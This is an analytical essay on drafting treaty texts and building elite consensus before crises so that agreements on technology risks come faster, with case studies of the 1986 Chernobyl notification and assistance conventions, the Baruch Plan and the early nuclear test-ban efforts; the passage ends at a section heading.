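# Preparing treaty texts and elite consensus in advance for rapid international agreement on technology risks

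## What can be prepared before an international negotiation begins

Part of the work of negotiating an international agreement can be done before governments decide to negotiate. Researchers write draft treaty articles, scientists settle technical definitions, and diplomats and campaigners look for states willing to lead. The practice has a long history in arms control and environmental law, and people worried about artificial intelligence have taken it up more recently.

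People prepare treaty texts and build elite consensus in advance because treaties usually take years, while attention from leaders and the public tends to jump after an accident, crisis or discovery and then fade. Treaties can be agreed faster. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. The question is what makes such speed possible and how much of it can be arranged beforehand.

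General data on how long treaty negotiations take are poor. According to the abstract of *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006), a conference paper, scholars had not collected data on a large number of agreements across different subjects. Data on trade agreements are better. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* gives an average of 28 months for 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009, with large variation. The working paper behind it, *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), links longer talks to a larger number of participating countries. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group on intellectual property, listed mostly copyright and patent treaties around 2010 and concluded that negotiating the text generally took less than four years, and in many cases less than two.

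These figures make treaty negotiations look faster than they usually are, because both collections contain only talks that succeeded. KEI also had a reason to present treaties as quick, since it was arguing for a new one against a US government that thought treaties too slow. KEI states that the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property took three and a half years, but the dates it gives span more than four and a half. The durations also depend heavily on the starting date chosen. The group lists the Patent Law Treaty of 2000 among the talks that took one to two years, counting from 1998, but the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, had proposed such a treaty in 1983, and a committee of experts had worked on it from 1984 to 1990.

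### The stages of a treaty

A treaty begins with a mandate, a decision by governments to negotiate on a stated subject in a stated forum. Somebody then drafts a text. Delegations often negotiate from a rolling text, which they revise each session, with square brackets around the disputed words. If they get stuck, the chair or one of the states may offer a compromise draft without brackets, called a chair's text.

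Adoption fixes the form and content of a treaty's text. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), a treaty conference adopts a text by the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some forums instead require consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. States then sign the treaty. If it also requires ratification, signing does not bind a state to the treaty, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the interval before then gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty commonly enters into force, and so binds the states that have ratified it, once a fixed number of states have ratified.

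Preparation can most obviously shorten the drafting stage, but governments still have to bargain over the text. In KEI's account of the Paris Convention on industrial property, France wrote a draft treaty and a conference in 1880 accepted it as the basis for negotiation, but states did not adopt the convention until 1883. Advance work could shorten the bargaining if it settles technical matters on which governments don't strongly disagree, such as definitions or methods of verification (how parties check that others keep an agreement). Where governments do strongly disagree, drafting a clause well may only help them find out sooner what they disagree about.

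A group of states can also prepare the negotiating mandate by having a resolution ready and a forum and voting rule in mind. The choice between a two-thirds majority and consensus may affect the speed of agreement more than anything in the draft treaty.

Delay after a treaty is adopted deserves more attention than it gets. Negotiators finished the WIPO Copyright Treaty in December 1996, after less than two years on the text, but it did not enter into force until March 2002. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, treated this kind of delay as a separate problem and examined 61 multilateral environmental treaties that European countries had entered into since 1972 to see how negotiators might arrange talks so that acceptance comes sooner. Drafters can set a low number of ratifications for entry into force, or let states apply the treaty provisionally while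 ratification proceeds. They can choose a lighter instrument, such as an exchange of notes, which governments sometimes use specifically to avoid a vote in the legislature. They can also write a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The United Nations guide describes this as a simpler and faster way to make treaties. All of these options have drawbacks. For example, a treaty that binds ten states is quicker to bring into force than one that binds a hundred, but it may achieve much less.

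### Attention, windows and approval at home

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) gives the usual account of why attention fades, which it calls the "issue-attention cycle". The cycle has five stages. First, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts but not the public. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public and also makes people very confident that society can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, people gradually learn how much a solution would cost and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a great many of them. Interest then declines as some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened, others get bored, and a newer problem replaces this one in the news. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

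Downs argued that public attention to a problem falls partly from boredom and partly because people learn how much a solution would cost. If nobody has worked out a treaty proposal's costs in advance, opposition is therefore likely to emerge in the middle of the talks, just as support weakens. Downs also thought that institutions governments create while attention is high almost always persist, citing the US Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still operating after poverty had dropped out of the headlines. This is a reason for governments to establish at least a framework convention and a secretariat during a crisis, even if the limits must wait.

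Downs was writing about American domestic politics, and he did not think every problem goes through the cycle. The ones that do tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting drama. Many technology risks fit that description reasonably well before a disaster, but it is an assumption that the cycle also applies to diplomacy. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a later test on American data, supports one part of Downs's account, finding that government organizations were most active during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. If the same holds between states, a negotiation that needs three years to produce a text will finish well after governments are readiest to act.

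The political scientist John Kingdon called that moment a policy window. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize, he divided policymaking into three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, the policy stream contains the proposals that specialists develop and debate, and the politics stream includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is a limited, often brief period in which someone can join the three. Preparation, in Kingdon's terms, is work in the policy stream. It cannot open a window by itself, but if no proposals are ready when a window opens, the window may close before anything is decided.

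The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas that are "lying around". Advocates of advance drafting like this remark, but Friedman was describing which policy a government adopts in a crisis. He did not claim that having a policy ready makes the government act sooner, or that the policy will be a good one. A ready text may change the content of an agreement without making it happen any sooner.

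Two governments that both want a treaty may still fail to get one. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a game on two boards. Negotiators deal with each other on one board, and on the other each must obtain approval at home, either formally from a legislature or informally from groups such as ministries, the armed forces, trade unions or the public. A government's win-set is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary support at home if put to a yes or no. Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

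Suppose two governments, A and B, are discussing a hazardous technology and there are three possible treaties. A's legislature thinks a duty to report accidents is worthless on its own and will approve only a treaty with inspections. B's armed forces dislike all inspections until a serious accident at home makes some tolerable.

| Possible treaty | Could A get it approved? | Could B, before the accident? | Could B, after the accident? |
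|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States report accidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. States report accidents and admit inspectors to declared sites | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. States admit inspectors anywhere at a day's notice | Yes | No | No |

Before the accident, the win-sets do not overlap, so no draft would help. Afterward, both include treaty 2. If someone has already written treaty 2 and officials on both sides have read it, the negotiators can turn to it immediately. If the only draft is treaty 3, they may spend the window for agreement finding out that B cannot accept it.

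Putnam pointed out that a negotiator with a visibly large win-set is easier to push around, because the other side knows how much he could get through at home. If the accident were so grave that B's armed forces would accept even treaty 3, B's negotiators would have reason to hide this. A campaign that openly widens support in one country therefore makes agreement more likely but weakens that country's bargaining position on the terms. Putnam also distinguished a government that breaks its word for advantage from one that cannot keep it because it failed to win approval at home. Agreeing a text in a hurry, before anyone has consulted the legislature, makes the second kind of failure more likely.

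Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. His research suggested that a minority in each government had already favored the policy foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately wanted the stimulus and let himself be pushed into it. These factions would probably have lost without the foreign pressure, which would have achieved little without their support. Having allies ready inside each government is therefore at least as important as having a text ready.

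### Texts, coalitions and public messages

Preparation is of three kinds. The most tangible is the writing of texts, from single definitions to complete treaties.

Another kind of preparation is building agreement among people and states. Elite consensus is broad agreement on a problem and its remedy among the scientists, officials, executives and politicians whom decision-makers listen to. Much of it forms in ordinary professional life, and some in track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different countries. The equivalent among states is a coalition led by a core group, a small set of governments that also steers the negotiation. In Putnam's terms, this work enlarges win-sets, or at least shows where they lie. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, a study of arms control for the Secure World Foundation, reports that individual diplomats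 have in some notable cases persuaded their own governments to back a treaty. Outside groups very rarely initiate a treaty, but they often give a hesitant government the confidence to go ahead.

The last kind of preparation is public messaging that explains the risk and a particular remedy, which campaigners can use as soon as a trigger occurs. The hope is that this will hold public attention for longer and turn general alarm into demand for something a government could sign. According to Bennett, campaigners have the most influence after a treaty is adopted, when they press more states to join and help make use of the weapon shameful. He found that they had much less influence on the treaty process for nuclear weapons.

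How ready a text is depends on how many governments have already raised objections to it and seen it change, much more than on its length or polish. The least ready is a model text, a complete draft agreement written by people without a mandate to negotiate, such as researchers or campaigners. One example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which covers AI that would exceed humans at all cognitive tasks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several others, along with the objection that states could not ratify and implement any such treaty in the short to medium term. Expert guidelines are readier. They are seldom in treaty form, but an official body has usually issued them, and governments may have commented on them or even applied them. A tabled draft is readier still, because a government has formally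 put it before other governments and must therefore be prepared to defend it. The readiest is a text that states negotiated and then shelved, because it records what they could accept and marks in brackets what they could not.

Access to copyright works for people with visual and hearing disabilities, one subject in KEI's list, passed through most of these grades. WIPO and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, convened a working group on it in 1982, and model provisions followed in 1983. An expert proposed a treaty in 1985. The World Blind Union presented a full draft in November 2008, and Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay formally tabled it in May 2009. States adopted the resulting Marrakesh Treaty in June 2013. The draft took only six months to be tabled, but expert provisions had by then been available for a quarter of a century, with little urgency to turn them into law.

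### The claim and its rival

All this work rests on the claim that preparation makes agreement faster. To test it, the natural point to start measuring is the trigger, because salience begins to decline from then. The measurement can end at adoption or at entry into force, and the choice may change the result. A fast agreement is also not necessarily a valuable one, since governments can agree quickly on very little.

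Bennett offers the most direct support, drawing on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and a review of ten arms control treaties. He concluded that in most cases substantial work on definitions and verification had gone on for years or decades before formal talks began, and that this work must be in place when an opportunity for agreement arises. But he chose the treaties partly for their many ratifications and good compliance, so his sample was unlikely to include prepared drafts that came to nothing. If most failed proposals also had decades of drafting behind them, the drafting does little to explain why these treaties succeeded.

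The opposing view is that states agree quickly only when their interests already match. Bennett's own findings lend it support, since he describes arms control treaties as bargains in which states seek relative advantage, and he considers favorable geopolitical circumstances essential. On this view, a ready text is mostly a result of governments already expecting to agree. They put money and good diplomats into drafts where they expect agreement, and the drafts then get credit for agreements that would have happened anyway.

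The two claims can both be partly true. Matching interests might decide whether there is a treaty at all, and preparation whether it takes one year or five. Preparation might also change what governments take their interests to be, for example by showing a ministry that it can tolerate inspections or an industry that a substitute exists, which would greatly weaken the rival claim. The informative cases are those with only a prepared text or only matching interests, such as a finished draft on a subject where major powers disagreed, or a quick agreement for which nobody had written anything. Where the governments that wanted a treaty had also prepared the text, a fast result fits both claims, and the dates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

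## The nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl, 1986

After the explosion at Chernobyl, governments had to deal with several subjects at once. They already had expert guidelines on accident reporting and emergency assistance, and they turned both into treaties within five months. Agreements on liability and reactor safety took years, and the duty to report did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Because the same accident raised all these subjects, the case comes close to a test of whether a ready text speeds agreement. The comparison is imperfect because some subjects would have placed much heavier burdens on governments than others.

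### Guidelines in place of a treaty

In the mid-1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, worked on an emergency assistance treaty for all its members. The treaty proved unattainable, according to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of legal studies from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, though four neighboring Nordic countries had already signed a binding assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963.

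The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 revived interest. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked the agency's executive body, the Board of Governors, to have government representatives prepare a convention. In a resolution adopted in February 1982, the Board asked only for a group of experts to study the "most appropriate means" of responding. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, states recognized the benefits of a binding treaty but expected the negotiation to take time, so they preferred to write advisory rules first and perhaps build a treaty on them later. An American expert said more bluntly in 1986 that the international community had not been ready for such conventions until the previous few months.

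The experts met in the summer of 1982 and recommended a single set of provisions on assistance. Neighboring states could use it as a model for their own agreements, or two states could accept it on the spot during an emergency. A five-day meeting in April 1983 produced the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984). Another meeting, in May 1984, produced its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985). The assistance guidelines took almost two years from the Board's resolution to the printed document, and the reporting guidelines took almost three, though drafting meetings took up very little of that time.

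The Los Angeles Times' report on the adoption of the conventions, *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*, mentioned that the Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines. The list of participants that the IAEA printed with the guidelines confirms that Soviet experts took part, alongside experts from the United States and 17 other countries. The Soviet Union nevertheless took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident. Helping to draft the guidelines did not commit it to faster disclosure, since they only recommended what neighboring states might put into agreements with each other. When reporters asked IAEA director general Hans Blix what the new convention would have changed, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

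### From the explosion to two treaties

The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. In early May, Australia proposed agreements on notification and on assistance, and West Germany pressed for special meetings of the Board and of the General Conference, in which all the agency's members sit. On May 14, less than three weeks after the accident, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, even though his government had the most obvious reason to resist a new duty.

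The Board ordered the drafting of both agreements on May 21, and the agency's staff prepared working drafts. Experts from 62 countries then negotiated in Vienna from July 21 to August 15, as the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. They settled both texts by consensus. Indonesia's expert called the speed remarkable. On September 26 the General Conference adopted the conventions, again by consensus, and 50 countries signed them immediately.

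The drafters had also made entry into force very easy. Only three states had to consent to be bound, and a state could do so by signature alone, without ratification. It could also declare that it would apply the convention provisionally. Argentina's expert objected that a state would now be bound if it signed without mentioning ratification, and he called the low number of states required "a worrying indication of the interests" behind the conventions. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three states bound themselves on the day of adoption, and that convention entered into force on October 27.

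The assistance convention had the same entry clause but did not enter into force until February 26, 1987. The Los Angeles Times noted that many states would need legislation for it, since the convention gives foreign emergency workers immunity from arrest and taxes. Governments still had to do this work despite the well-prepared text, which is a plausible reason for the delay.

### What the negotiators took from the guidelines

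The conventions mostly use "shall" for what states are to do, where the guidelines use "should". The comparison below sets the reporting guidelines beside the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the Centre for International Law's clean copy of the adopted treaty.

| Subject | Reporting guidelines | Notification convention |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to report | An actual or potential release that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" (3.1) | Nearly the same test, now binding (Art. 1) |
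| Practical trigger | The plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities, and the planning zone reaches over the border (3.3) | None |
| Who must hear of it | Neighboring states that have an arrangement | All states that may be physically affected, and the IAEA (Art. 2) |
| Contents of the report | Facility, nature and time of the accident, release, weather, protective measures, monitoring results (4.3.2) | The same items, plus location, assumed cause and predicted behavior of the release (Art. 5) |
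| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day, with frequent tests of the links (4.2) | Available continuously, with no duty to test (Art. 7) |
| Confidentiality | Covers all the information (4.3.4) | Covers only what the reporting state gives in confidence (Art. 5) |
| Joint planning and exercises | A full section (5) | Left to optional agreements between states (Art. 9) |

The convention also added a procedure for disputes and duties for the agency, which must pass on every notification. A state without nuclear activities that borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the agency to study a radiation monitoring system for it.

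The assistance convention stayed closer to its model, and its preamble acknowledges the agency's guidelines.

| Subject | Assistance guidelines | Assistance convention |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to help | None (1.4) | None, but a state must answer a request promptly (Art. 2) |
| Control of the work | The requesting state has overall control, and the helpers' leader directs the team (2.1) | Nearly the same (Art. 3) |
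| Contact points and confidential information | States name contacts and protect secrets (3, 4) | The same, now binding (Arts. 4, 6) |
| Costs | The requesting state pays unless both agree otherwise (5.1) | Help may be free; if not, the requesting state pays (Art. 7) |
| Damage during the work | The requesting state handles claims against the helpers (6) | The same, plus compensation for the helpers' own injuries and losses (Art. 10) |
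| Immunities | Those "necessary" for the work (7.1) | Immunity from arrest, legal process and taxes (Art. 8) |
| Ending the help | Either side may ask in writing, after consultation (9) | The same (Art. 11) |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then arbitration (10) | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice (Art. 13) |
| Joint contingency plans | Recommended (3.3) | Left out |

When they join, states can make a declaration opting out of the main rules on damage, immunities and the settlement of disputes. The negotiators thus made the advice legally binding but left the most burdensome parts optional. The most useful addition is probably the duty of states to tell the agency in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could send.

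The notification convention left out some of the recommendations it was based on. Argentina's expert complained that it did not include all those on reportable events and joint planning, and he wanted technical committees to continue the work. Iran's expert proposed that the article on agreements between states should at least mention advance emergency planning. When others objected to the word "emergency", he dropped it, but the American expert still opposed the proposal, and Iran gave way.

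The final text requires a state to report an accident if a release has crossed or may cross a border and could be of radiological safety significance for another state. The state that has the accident makes the initial judgment on both conditions. Experts from Switzerland, Canada and Portugal asked for a clearer threshold. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed requiring a report whenever a state took emergency measures to protect its own population, but the meeting did not accept this.

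The convention therefore probably would not have required an earlier report from Chernobyl. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, said the delay came from a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realize that contamination would leave Soviet territory. A government that sincerely believed the contamination would stay within its borders could have kept quiet under the convention too. The rejected proposal would have worked better because it would have required a report once the Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat, the day after the explosion.

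### Weapons, liability and reactor safety

Most governments at the Vienna meeting wanted the notification convention to cover every kind of nuclear accident. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a text without exceptions, but two of the five nuclear-weapon states opposed it. Until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons activities, even an implicit one. He argued that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to justify detailed duties. India's expert answered that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear-weapon states would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

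On the last day the chairman, Ambassador van Gorkom of the Netherlands, proposed adding an article saying that states "may notify" others of accidents the convention does not cover. Everyone accepted it. Iran's expert, who had earlier said he would block consensus, decided not to, and Spain dropped its threat to stay out. India also joined, while calling the drafts "flawed by congenital defects". The five nuclear-weapon states pledged in September to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbor. The convention does cover military reactors, which Australia's expert described as unique for a multilateral treaty.

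A few more months of talks would probably not have made the reporting of weapons accidents compulsory. Moser, in the collection by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, attributes the lack of a requirement to nuclear-weapon states' refusal to accept international rules for their military sector. If anything, the deadline helped, since the American expert said it would be irresponsible not to approve conventions that the world's public urgently wanted, and the United States went from wanting no mention of weapons accidents to accepting a voluntary clause. In Putnam's terms, public alarm had slightly enlarged the American win-set.

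Governments were also far from agreeing on liability. West European governments said that Chernobyl had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation. It argued that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for determining liability. Luxembourg's expert said his government was unlikely to sign the assistance convention without a rule on responsibility. He found it unacceptable that a state could cause an accident, send help to a victim and then demand reimbursement.

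States adopted the Joint Protocol on nuclear liability in 1988, and it entered into force in 1992. It connected two older treaties, the Paris and Vienna conventions, so that a plant operator in a country belonging to one would also be liable for damage in countries belonging to the other. The protocol was useful but much narrower than the demands of 1986. Austria had wanted governments themselves to be responsible, which the protocol did not require, and the Soviet Union belonged to neither of the older treaties.

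Binding rules for reactor safety took even longer. Blix said in September 1986 that the agency would consider mandatory minimum standards. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the accident, and it entered into force in 1996. Even then, the convention committed them to fundamental safety principles rather than detailed standards.

### Was it the text or the price?

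The dates are weaker evidence for preparation than they first appear, because the slower subjects also had existing texts. The subjects with guidelines took five months, while liability took two years and reactor safety took eight. Liability already had two complete treaties. For reactor safety, the agency had a series of technical standards and guides, some of which the experts relied on when they wrote the reporting guidelines. These standards and guides were written for operators and regulators, and nobody had turned them into duties between states, but a lack of text can hardly explain an eight-year wait.

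The difference in cost explains more. A strict safety treaty could force a government to rebuild or close reactors, and in 1989 the Soviet Union was still running 17 or 18 of the type that had exploded at Chernobyl. A liability treaty could expose a state or its industry to enormous claims. A duty to report costs very little until there is an accident. The same is true of a reporting channel like the one between the United States and China for AI incidents. Under the terms agreed in Vienna, the state where an accident happened could still judge whether it had a duty to report it, and no state had to send help. The experts from Belgium, Brazil and the United States all stressed that the conventions should require no extra money for the agency or had no financial implications.

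Governments with nuclear programs also stood to gain from the conventions. Several delegations said that the conventions would restore public confidence in nuclear energy, and Italy's expert thought it unwise to keep developing nuclear power without public support. Peter D. Cameron (1988), a legal scholar who studied the two conventions, observed that after Chernobyl all governments with nuclear plants saw a common interest in internationally organized safety measures. This supports the view that states agree quickly when their interests already match.

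The light burden on states does not by itself explain the agreement, however. Reporting and assistance would have been no more burdensome in 1982, when the Board passed over a proposal for a convention, or in 1985, when both sets of guidelines were in print and no treaty followed. The treaties came only after Chernobyl, which was a much stronger trigger than Three Mile Island because it spread fallout across Europe and made it much harder to treat reactor safety as each country's own business. We can therefore learn little about the value of the guidelines by comparing the two accidents.

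The guidelines probably saved months rather than years. Experts had settled the assistance guidelines in only five days in 1983, so a group with strong political backing might have written a short treaty from scratch by the end of 1986 or in early 1987. But negotiators starting with nothing would have been less likely to meet the deadline set by the special session in September. They would also have had to find out whether the Soviet Union and the United States would accept the basic rules on reporting and assistance, which experts from both countries had already worked on. The worst dispute of August 1986 was over weapons, on which the guidelines had offered no compromise.

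### The notification convention in use

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organizations. The IAEA has had to go beyond the treaty because a number of later events fell outside its strict scope. Working practice has also supplied much of the detail that the negotiators left out in 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA describe a round-the-clock emergency center that handles events with possible radiological consequences whatever their cause, and an operations manual that since 1989 has set out how states and the IAEA should carry out the two conventions.

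The system works better when a government wants to report. After the earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima in March 2011, the Japanese regulator alerted the agency the same day. But in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected airborne ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, and no state reported a release. The concentrations outside the source region were low, so a government could have argued that the release had no radiological safety significance for anyone else, a judgment the convention leaves to governments.

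## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the test ban of 1963

Giving up nuclear weapons, or even the freedom to test them, was a much larger concession for nuclear states than agreeing to report reactor accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over both, each time with a detailed proposal already written. The 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy produced no agreement, but in July 1963 the two governments and Britain took only ten days to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

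The two proposals differed so much in ambition that comparing them cannot separate the effect of having a text ready from other causes. The test ban alone is better evidence, because the Soviet Union rejected a draft in August 1962 and accepted nearly the same draft eleven months later.

### A plan written in under eight weeks

In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the United Nations should have an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control the new technology, and the General Assembly set it up the following month. The United States had no detailed plan to propose. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged international control on Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but he did not specify how to verify it or what should happen to existing weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that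 serious thinking about control started late because so few people had known that the bomb existed.

On January 7, 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which handed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the leading physicist, and the others came from business. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants first met on January 23, visited the atomic plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and wrote almost continuously from February 25. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which they produced, is dated March 16.

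The consultants assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. If states kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would always be trying to catch a government that had everything it needed for a bomb. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own all mining, refining and production of fissionable material. States could not carry out any activity with a military use, but they could do research and run power plants under the authority's license, using fuel it supplied.

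The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be far behind the others if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and facilities in phases, but only after the authority existed. Until then, American work would continue as before.

The plan had gaps that more time might have exposed. It relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant adding a different isotope to make the fuel hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticized the idea almost as soon as the report became public. General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the atomic bomb project, called a group of its scientists together to review how much safety denaturants offered, according to the State Department's press notice of April 9, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Denaturing never worked as the consultants hoped. The consultants also left open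 whether the United Nations would destroy the existing bombs or keep them, probably on purpose, since supporters of control disagreed about it.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who knew little about atomic matters, to present a plan. He did so largely because Congress and conservatives would accept Baruch, a sensible concern since any treaty would need approval at home. But Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the existing report, and he obtained the power to make policy and used it.

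On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counter-proposal five days later.

| Subject | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main means of control | A UN authority owns fissionable materials and all dangerous plants | The authority owns dangerous plants, while private firms keep mining and refining | A ban on making, keeping and using atomic weapons |
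| Early steps | States set up the authority, and the United States then transfers its assets in phases | A survey of Soviet resources comes first | States destroy all atomic weapons within three months of entry into force |
| Violations | Warning and cooperation, with no automatic punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each state punishes violations under its own laws |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

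Los Alamos National Laboratory says the original report depended on transparency and cooperation between the two powers. Baruch's version depended more on threats. His demand to abolish the veto got most of the attention, though it probably mattered little. Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. The only real penalty would be war, which other states could threaten without a UN vote. Baruch also made it hard to compromise on the veto by telling the American public how important it was.

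The opening survey was a more reasonable ground for Soviet refusal. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. It would have to disclose both its progress and its uranium at the start, and the United States could then decide whether to go on. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet order of steps was just as one-sided, because it required the only country with bombs to destroy them before anyone had a working way to detect secret programs.

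Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the American government had given up any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet government was doing much the same. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Control without the Soviet Union would have been pointless, so its abstention effectively blocked the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

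### Could any plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the American military as a threat to their state's existence. Any sequence of steps for carrying out the plan would have favored one side. By August 1945 Stalin had fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

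Many American officials also wanted to keep their atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected the American monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome, and that a different outcome would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides.

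Agreement may have been possible. The consultants seem to have believed that their plan could work, and a foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published as Congress prepared for a second round of strategic arms talks, still called it "an early, serious attempt". A more knowledgeable envoy might have left out the survey and avoided the quarrel over the veto. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what writers on AI have taken from nuclear history, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. If so, a fairer plan might have had a better chance.

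The pessimistic view is more convincing, because a plan fair enough for Stalin would have required the United States to disarm early, which it would not consider. Still, there is much less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, and nobody formally offered Moscow the consultants' original version.

The report was impressively drafted, and scientists and diplomats in Washington had come close to an elite consensus. But no Soviet scientist or official had helped write the plan, and most early American proposals had barely considered how Moscow would respond.

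### Fallout makes testing a public issue

Governments would give up less under a test ban, because they could keep the weapons they had. A ban also attracted public support because of fallout, a concern that had little to do with arms control. At the end of February 1954, an American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One crew member died, and *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an introduction to declassified American documents, says radiation certainly contributed. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere.

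The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics, while its own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. This radioactive element behaves like calcium in the body and collects in bones and teeth. In December 1958, scientists, doctors and residents in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed this Baby Tooth Survey, published early results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born as testing increased. The survey eventually collected around 300,000 teeth. It could show only that children were absorbing fallout, not that the fallout had made them ill, but it let parents take part in what had been a dispute among experts.

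Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, supported a test ban. President Eisenhower complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission. At a meeting on the Pacific tests in April 1962, a note-taker recorded that everyone except President Kennedy seemed to think radiation in milk was no real problem. The note appears in *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of American arms control documents from the Kennedy years by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

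The campaign against fallout mainly targeted open-air tests. These were also the easiest tests to detect from abroad, which later made a treaty without inspections possible.

### Five years on inspections

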